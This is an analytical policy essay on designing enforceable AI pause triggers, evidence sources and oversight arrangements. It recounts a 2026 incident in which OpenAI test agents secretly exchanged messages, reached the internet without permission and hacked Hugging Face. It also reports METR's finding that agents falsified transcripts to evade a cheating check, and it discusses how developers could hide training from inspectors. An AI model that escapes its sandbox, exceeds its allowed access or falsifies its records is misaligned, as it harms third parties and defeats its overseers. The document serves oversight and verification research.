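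France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks, but Iran's response did not satisfy them. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time failed a week later, and the sanctions returned the next day.

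The default worked as its drafters intended, but Russia and China called the move invalid, and Iran still did not open its bombed sites to inspectors. The resolution also left unclear whether a country that left the deal would lose its right to start the procedure. When the United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving, most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant. If Iran now satisfied every demand, lifting the sanctions would still require a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

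An AI clause could use the same method without these faults. Suppose a pause agreement has ten members, and one developer has missed its test deadline. Under the rule "Training stops in seven days unless seven members vote to let it continue," the developer's allies would have the hard task of finding seven votes to prevent the stop. The clause should also name who may give notice, and end the stop automatically when an inspector reports that the developer has passed the test.

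### A ladder of interim measures

The ladder below extends the restrictions suggested for a missed deadline, with cheap steps for weak evidence and more costly ones for stronger evidence.

| Interim measure | What sets it off | What an innocent developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the records: delete no logs, test results or versions of the model | Any formal request for a test | The cost of storage |
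| Keep the model where it is: no release of its weights, and no copies to other sites or affiliates | An observable proxy, such as the model's reaching most of the staff | Perhaps a delayed launch |
| Bar the model from AI research | A missed deadline, or a test result that is worrying or inconclusive | Some speed, though researchers can use older models |
| Cap the training run at a stated amount of compute | A further week of silence | The improvement beyond the cap |
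| Halt the training run and save the latest version | Two weeks of silence, or a test result that points to the capability | Part of its lead, though the chips can serve customers meanwhile |

Reversibility matters both for what the developer does and for the measures imposed on it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, so the ban on release comes early, when the evidence is still thin. Deleting a model is just as final and would destroy evidence, so it should never be an interim measure. Halting a training run is less drastic, because developers routinely save copies during training and can resume from the last one. They would still lose weeks of work time, which may matter a great deal in a close race.

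The cap is the hardest measure to enforce from outside. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building limits on computation into the chips, which would keep a run within its cap without the developer's cooperation. Until such chips exist, an inspector would have to read the usage records at the data centre.

FirstEnergy offered the NRC a kind of ladder, but the company devised it in a day. One NRC official later described its measures as "window dressing", since a slightly cooler reactor would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. The staff had given more weight to the operator who would start the emergency cooling, but after accepting the deal they learned that this person would have other duties too. Agreeing on measures in advance would give engineers time to check that each one has an effect, and leave less to settle by telephone.

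Courts have long issued temporary orders of this sort. In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the House of Lords held that a party seeking such an order need only show "a serious question to be tried". The judge then weighs the harm each side would suffer from a mistake. The party that obtains the order normally must promise to compensate the other if it loses at trial.

An AI agreement could include a similar promise, backed by a fund that all the developers pay into. A developer that cooperated with the test would recover part of its losses from the halt if its model proved harmless. This would lower F, so a decider would need less evidence before acting. A developer that had refused the test should get nothing for the weeks it spent refusing.

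## Finding evidence the developer does not control

Each of those interim measures starts when someone receives new information, and most of the arrangements described so far rely on the developer to supply it. In July 2026 OpenAI could not have supplied it, because it took nine days to realise that its own agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken into another company's computers. By then the victim had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

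### The OpenAI agent incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It then tested its models' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant the agents in these tests to work alone and offline, but they exchanged messages and got onto the internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* cover the days around the disclosure.

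| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents, the earliest that OpenAI lists |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service. The leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
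| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. The agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose. OpenAI gets in touch, unaware that the agents are its own |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover agents breaking into its own systems |
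| 20 July | OpenAI connects those agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and tells the public the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |
| 21 September | A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly publishes a brief on the incident |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN panel's finding that OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. An alert in June did not stop the testing either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

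If a clause had required OpenAI to report "on becoming aware that it has lost control of a model", OpenAI could honestly have stayed silent until 19 July. If the clause had covered "any unauthorised connection from a test environment to the internet", the duty to report would have begun in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Engineers would have needed only to report what they saw, without judging how dangerous it was. Like the other proxies, an unauthorised connection should first lead to an inspection.

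California says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, while OpenAI points to its own alert of 19 July. According to Willison's timeline, both accounts are partly right. The alert revealed the agents inside OpenAI's network, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that the two intrusions were one, which it could not have worked out without Hugging Face's records.

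OpenAI also erased evidence without meaning to hide it when it rebuilt the damaged service in early July and cleared the agents' messages in the process. A duty to preserve records should therefore cover ordinary maintenance. The rule "The developer shall copy an affected system before repairing it" would be enough, and would delay the repair only slightly.

Other developers also learned late about their agents' behaviour. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed hacking by its models during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

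### What the outside investigators could see

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI, to its credit, invited them back and gave them more.

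OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. METR therefore could not look into who had seen what in May, which is probably what someone enforcing a trigger would most want to know. OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from the report, though METR states that the report notes every important removal.

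METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but narrower inquiries could supply basic facts sooner.

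California struggled to get evidence from OpenAI even though it had the legal power to demand it. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The complaint describes the rest of the response as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company had made only 27 of the incidents public.

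These are one side's claims. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and dealt constructively with the state. Boone also notes that in October OpenAI reported gaps in its monitoring of agents used inside the company.

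The difference between 80 and 27 does not prove concealment, because many of the other incidents may have been trivial. But OpenAI decided which ones to publish, so outsiders cannot check. A clause should require a complete list of incidents, one line each, and let the inspector choose which to examine in full.

### Where else to look

A drafter can name several sources of evidence in a clause. Each has a weak point, and somebody who could exploit it.

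| Source | What it can show | Who could suppress it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | What a model did in tests, and what management left out of its report | The developer, through confidentiality agreements, threats to jobs or shares, or a small isolated team |
| Cloud and chip records | How many chips a developer has, and when it used them | A supplier that has invested in the developer, by staying silent; the developer, by using its own data centre or splitting the work among several |
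| Power use | Roughly how busy a site is | The site's owner, by generating its own power or running other work as cover |
| Outside victims | That a model got out, when, and what it did | The victim, to protect its reputation or a business relationship; the developer, by paying for a confidential settlement |
| Users' findings | What a released model can do | The developer, by closing accounts or keeping the model in-house |
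| Logs held by a third party | Whether anyone has changed a record since the developer filed it | The developer, by filing incomplete logs; the custodian, if it depends on the developer's fees |
| On-site inspection | Almost anything, if the inspectors choose what to examine | The developer, by limiting dates, rooms and files, or by delaying the visit |

A victim's records are hard for a developer to alter because they sit on someone else's computers. Hugging Face could date and describe the attack without OpenAI's help. But a victim exists only after a model has done damage. A victim may also be unable to identify the attacker, as Hugging Face was, or unwilling to pursue the matter. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the authorities. A trigger should therefore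 be based on the facts of the intrusion, whether or not the victim wants to pursue it.

Victims also need somewhere to report the evidence they find. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but had no list of developers running hacking tests that week. If every developer had been required to register such tests with an inspectorate beforehand, an official could have asked a handful of companies to check their logs that day. OpenAI might then have found its agents three days before its own alert flagged them.

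Users know little about a model they have never used, but what they find in a released model can suggest the least that an unreleased one can do. OpenAI describes the internal model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on Sol also took part. If users show that a released model can do something dangerous, an inspector can reasonably presume that its unreleased successor can too, until the developer produces evidence to the contrary. This works only if the developer's terms of use let outsiders test the released model and publish what they find.

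### What researchers propose for verifying an agreement

Two reports examine how governments could check one another's AI development, and much of what they propose would work on companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take three tasks: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that a model's test results are genuine. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others:

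1. Security features inside AI chips, which would record what the chips do.
2. Devices that tap the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors, such as power meters, combined with checks on the work a data centre declares.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Spying by national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues consider the last three closest to ready because they need little new technology, but expect that a determined government could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, and that such access can often replace missing technology, but that most of the other methods need years of research. In November 2024, they estimated that one kind of monitoring device for existing chips could be ready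 for use in under two years, which was optimistic for hardware that must withstand tampering by a state.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can distinguish training from other work when a government is trying to disguise the training. Baker and colleagues would instead use power readings to estimate how much work a data centre did in total, and compare that with what its operator declared. Inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to check that the declarations are true.

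Inspectors can compare the chip-hours they cannot account for with the number a banned training run would need. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, giving it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (10,000 × 24 × 30), and a banned run would need 1 million. If inspectors can confirm how 6.5 million chip-hours were used, the remaining 0.7 million are too few for the run. If they can confirm only 5 million, the remaining 2.2 million could hide two such runs.

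A developer could also combine unexplained hours from different sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small sites. Because the method measures only the amount of computation, inspectors could use it to enforce a cap on training, but it would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet.

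Combining sources of evidence helps if they fail independently. Three such sources that each catch a violation half the time would together catch it seven times out of eight. But a developer that moved its project to an undeclared data centre with its own generators and a small live-in team could defeat the chip records, the power readings and the staff reports at once. A drafter should therefore include at least one source that such a move would not affect, such as chip manufacturers' sales records or a victim's logs.

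### Staff who know, and how few they may be

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The value of interviews depends on whether those people can lie undetected.

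A party that wants to cheat can influence both numbers. It can choose a small group, house them together, restrict their contact with outsiders and promise them a share of the proceeds. A state can also threaten their families. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do:

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports within a year |
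|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The independence assumption overstates the chance that someone in a small group will speak out, since people chosen for loyalty and living together will probably all stay silent for the same reasons. For now, a frontier training run involves so many people that a company would struggle to hide one from its own staff. This will become easier as companies hand more of the work to AI agents, because fewer humans will need to know about the run.

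A clause can make isolation harder by requiring the developer to give the inspector a current list of everyone who works on a frontier model, and to let the inspector interview people on the list without a manager present. The inspector would have reason to ask about a sharp drop in the number of people listed. If the developer will not make its staff available, the clause should treat that as a refusal of inspection.

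It should also void any confidentiality agreement that forbids staff to speak to the inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting whistleblowers to private reports on a narrow set of matters, which addresses most of the concern about trade secrets. The financial risk to staff is harder to address. An engineer with shares worth several million dollars could lose a lot of money if a report halts training, and legal protection against dismissal does not make up for that. Under American securities law, informants receive between 10% and 30% of what the regulator collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. On those terms, an AI regulator whose fines are capped at $1 million could not match the value of the engineer's shares.

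Even a well-paid informant can't report a problem they haven't recognised. The OpenAI team that noticed the traffic in May had apparently not concluded that there was anything to expose. Interviewers will therefore learn more by asking "What did the agents do last month that surprised you?" than by asking "Has the company broken the agreement?"

### State laws that require reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the state's emergency office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to notify the office of the attack on Hugging Face, because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation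 OpenAI was running. The attack still looks like the kind of event legislators had in mind.

The second point is open to argument. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption does not apply. The company's lawyer would reply that nothing in the incident came close to a catastrophe.

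The developer first decides whether an incident is reportable, using facts that only it has. If it decides the incident is not, the state receives nothing and has no decision to review. The attorney general can sue over a missing report, but has to hear of the incident some other way. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. SB 53 does let members of the public, including victims, report incidents to the emergency office, but such a report does not oblige the developer to answer. KQED points out that California's data-breach law makes a hacked company disclose the breach, while no equivalent rule makes the developer whose model did the hacking announce it publicly.

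New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Announcing the law in December 2025, the governor's office said the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A shorter period helps, but when it starts matters more. On 20 July, OpenAI realised what had happened, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August, both after the attack. If the period had started when the team noticed the traffic in late May, even the 15-day limit would have expired by mid-June, several weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

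European rules also have a gap. The Next Web reports that they may not cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only internally.

In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits could fill a gap in the reporting laws, because an auditor with access to the raw records can look for incidents that the developer decided not to report. But an annual audit will come too late to help with urgent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. A useful audit would sample the incidents the developer classed as minor and publish how many the auditor would have classed differently. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least be able to reject one.

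SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or the company has broken the law. An engineer who maintains an ordinary internal service, like the one the agents overloaded in July, might not qualify. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but that helps only if the incident was reportable. An AI clause should protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a listed event, whatever their job and whether or not the event turns out to be dangerous.

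### When AI systems alter the evidence

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the program scoring their test would read the transcripts and mark them down for cheating. METR does not suggest that the agents were trying to mislead investigators, but investigators had to rely on the same transcripts.

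In its safety policy, Anthropic warns of a worse version of this problem. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, "much of the key evidence" may be suspect because they could have manipulated it. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence, which is right because the standards would apply to the developer's argument that its models are safe, not to the finding that triggers a stop. The passage is from Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

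Anthropic plans to use AI to search its own development logs for trouble. It is hard to see an alternative. METR also had to use AI agents for much of its reading because no small team could read that many long transcripts, though it called the agents often unreliable. But a reviewer that shares the suspect model's training may miss the same problems or help conceal what the model did. A clause can require that a model from another developer do the search and that people check a random sample of transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain false entries, a sample of 50 has a 97% chance of including at least one. If only one transcript in a thousand does, the chance is 5%, so sampling detects widespread tampering much more reliably than a single careful change.

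An outside custodian can help detect later changes to the developer's logs. Each day the developer computes a hash, a short code derived from its log files, and sends it to the custodian. If anyone later changes even one character of the files, they will produce a different hash. The custodian never sees the files, so trade secrets stay with the developer. But the hash doesn't show whether the log was accurate when it was written, so if an agent falsifies its transcript as it works, the false log will still have a valid hash.

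Catching that requires a second record that the agent cannot access. For example, a separate machine could log all traffic leaving the test environment, and an inspector could compare the log with the transcripts. Hugging Face's server logs were such a record, though nobody had planned it.

Rules against false records also need to change. Most punish a person who "knowingly" falsifies a record, but if an AI agent altered the log, there may be no such person. A safer clause would hold the developer responsible for the accuracy of its records, no matter who or what changed them, and would treat any record the developer cannot vouch for as missing. The developer would then have a good reason to keep its logs where its models cannot write to them.

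## Triggers inside a company: who starts them, who rules and who can repeal them

Accurate records are of little use unless someone who reads them can act on them. In an AI company that person is usually the chief executive, who is also responsible for sales and the company's competitive position. Anthropic has published its decision rules in unusual detail, so its policy is a useful example of how a company divides the powers to start, rule on and repeal a trigger.

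### Anthropic: two people decide

Under Anthropic's current policy, staff experts draft a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models. They collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The Trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares.

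A company can argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the order changes, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is a good rule because a company in a race can always make that argument. But the policy names nobody to judge how large a role the argument played. The chief executive and the officer approve the report's wording, and they would lose their final say if the role were major. They could keep it by basing the case on the model's own safety and mentioning rivals only in passing.

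The officer has too many jobs: overseeing the policy, interpreting it, approving development decisions under it, hearing complaints that the company has broken it, and proposing changes to it. Anthropic has reduced this problem a little. Staff can complain anonymously, and can take their complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

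Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer have already decided by then. Anthropic says it would like reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

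At least 200 employees see each report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance did, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It would be hard to keep 200 people quiet about a false report. However, the policy does not specify who picks these readers, and they can only complain about what they read. A drafter could give them more power by adding the sentence "Any ten employees who have read the full report may require an outside test."

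### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses a similar chain. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or an appointee decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee with a stronger power than anyone outside Anthropic's management has. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on terms that let this committee order "mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even if the model met the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the business. Because OpenAI agreed to these terms with two states, it cannot quietly drop them. But the power to halt a release does not cover a model that OpenAI uses only in-house, and it is unclear whether the wider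 phrase "mitigation measures" does.

Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer, leaving approval to an "appropriate" governance body. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils as examples. An employee with a worrying result could not tell from the framework who has to rule on it. All three companies leave the first decision to people who work for them.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

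In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would be outsiders with continuing, employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this first step alone.

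Amodei wants outsiders with staff passes because, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this line as the most useful admission in Amodei's essay. An outsider with a staff pass can catch this kind of partial disclosure much more easily than someone reading the finished report.

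The terms followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

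These terms are much better than the earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto has most of its effect before anyone uses it, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a sentence in the first draft. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the review of automated research that METR published on 5 November, which is a wider right than the October announcement describes. That work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. The next few reports will show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories.

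OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. The six will look for models that try to undermine their own training or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

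Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four were credible choices and that OpenAI deserved some credit for acting voluntarily. He also thought the agreements plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo did win one valuable right, to explain publicly what limits it worked under. If OpenAI withholds files, Apollo can at least tell readers that they were missing.

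Who funds an evaluator also matters. METR has long relied on donations rather than fees from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture would therefore risk much more than its evaluation fee by publishing a damning report. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither exists yet.

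### The case for a supervisor

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows each step beforehand. As a last step, the supervisor can intervene directly, for example by blocking a dividend or freezing a product. They argue that an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish lacks this independence and these powers, and is really an auditor who reports after the training run.

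They are a little unfair to METR, which Anthropic does not pay. For Accenture all three criticisms are correct.

Their alternative is a team inside each laboratory that a pooled fund pays and an independent body administers. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person holding the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, who could not dismiss them. The power would cover a short, published list of actions:

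- starting a training run above a stated amount of compute
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment

| Arrangement | Who can end it | Who controls what it publishes | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, apart from redactions in categories fixed beforehand | Nothing |
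| The assessors at OpenAI | Nobody needs to: Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months | The assessor, though OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay | Nothing |
| A bank supervisor | The state | The supervisor, within secrecy laws | A product, a dividend or, in the end, the bank's licence |
| The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose | The independent body | The supervisor, with the evidence kept confidential | The three listed actions |

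*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but it lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR is too small and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, but few people without them would know how to interpret the evidence.

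Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could create the supervisor they propose without a new law, since New York's banks once supervised one another through a clearing house that could expel members. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The four don't claim that giving a supervisor powers is enough. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

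### Liability, mistakes and competitors

A power to stop training would expose its holder to lawsuits. Suppose a six-person team halts a run for two weeks, at a cost of $100 million, and the model turns out to be harmless. No nonprofit could pay that, so the contract would have to protect the supervisor from claims over honest mistakes, and a compensation fund like the one already suggested would have to cover the developer. Supervisors will also share the blame for a disaster they could have stopped and didn't. Fear of that blame may do more harm than fear of lawsuits, because they may start stopping everything that looks odd. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise the general problem that people with too much personal exposure choose whichever decision is easiest to defend.

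Mistakes would be common at first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She would rather have companies publish their evidence so that standards can develop. If she is right, a supervisor appointed today would be halting training runs largely on personal judgement, which is a reason to keep each halt short. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast appeal, and a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act.

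Competition is the hardest problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the power take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that no company has to go first. They also admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure, or move the work abroad.

Defenders of the present arrangements can fairly reply that publishing a review can itself influence a company. Publication is most useful, though, when someone with power has to take notice of it. Within a week of METR's November review, Anthropic told investors that its research threshold was met, though outsiders cannot tell whether the review caused this. Securities law probably did at least as much, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and a company would not want its prospectus to deny what a respected evaluator had just suggested.

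A contract can specify that a particular finding by the evaluator bars a model from AI research for 14 days. The evaluator then needs no power to stop anything, because it only reports what it found and the consequence follows from terms the developer agreed to months earlier. This also reduces the evaluator's liability risk, since it would be answerable for the accuracy of a test and not for the decision to halt.

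### How many people should be able to start it

If only one person can start a procedure, that person's refusal ends the matter, as Dr Grayson's did. Adding initiators helps, but it also leads to more false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Each initiator raises the alarm over 60% of the dangerous models, and either misses the signs or is afraid to speak about the rest. Each also raises it over 5% of the harmless models.

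| Rule | Dangerous models that nobody reports, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| One initiator | 20 | 48 |
| Any one of three | 3 | 135 |
| Any one of five | Fewer than 1 | 215 |
| Two of three must agree | 18 | 7 |

The chance that all three stay silent is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Letting any one of three initiators raise the alarm, instead of relying on a single initiator, catches 17 more dangerous models but causes nearly 90 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if an alarm leads only to an inspection, but probably not if it halts training. Requiring two of the three to agree removes most of the false alarms, but misses almost as many dangerous models as a single initiator.

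These figures hold only if the three fail independently. Suppose that in one dangerous case out of five, the developer hides the crucial result from all of them. If each still speaks up in 60% of dangerous cases overall, the three together miss about 11 dangerous models instead of 3, and adding more initiators could not bring that below 10. Three initiators who read the same company report can therefore miss many more dangerous models than the table shows.

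The initiators should differ in who pays them and in what they can see. For an AI company, a reasonable set would be the safety officer, who knows the tests, the embedded evaluator, whose career does not depend on the company, and any ten employees who read the full report. A fourth could be an outside regulator, who has access to complaints from customers and victims. Each should be able to start a trigger without the chief executive's agreement, and none should also be the decider.

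### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

All of this does little good if the company can repeal the clause. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. On 24 February, it replaced that commitment with a list of measures it planned to take regardless of what others did and a list of more ambitious measures that it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone.

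Anthropic also gave reasons other than the worry about falling behind. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to others, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also came to doubt that it could meet its own highest standards. RAND, in a report on protecting model weights, described the top level of security as "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

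The company deserves credit for rejecting that option, which outsiders might never have noticed. But the argument from impossibility is weaker than it looks, because a pledge to pause is meant to make the company wait when a model needs a safeguard that nobody can build yet. Anthropic had really concluded that it did not want to wait unless others did too.

Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post. He had pushed for it for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might do so if rivals did not adopt similar commitments. He thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. His position is consistent with the escape clause he had proposed in 2024, though he was also defending his own draft.

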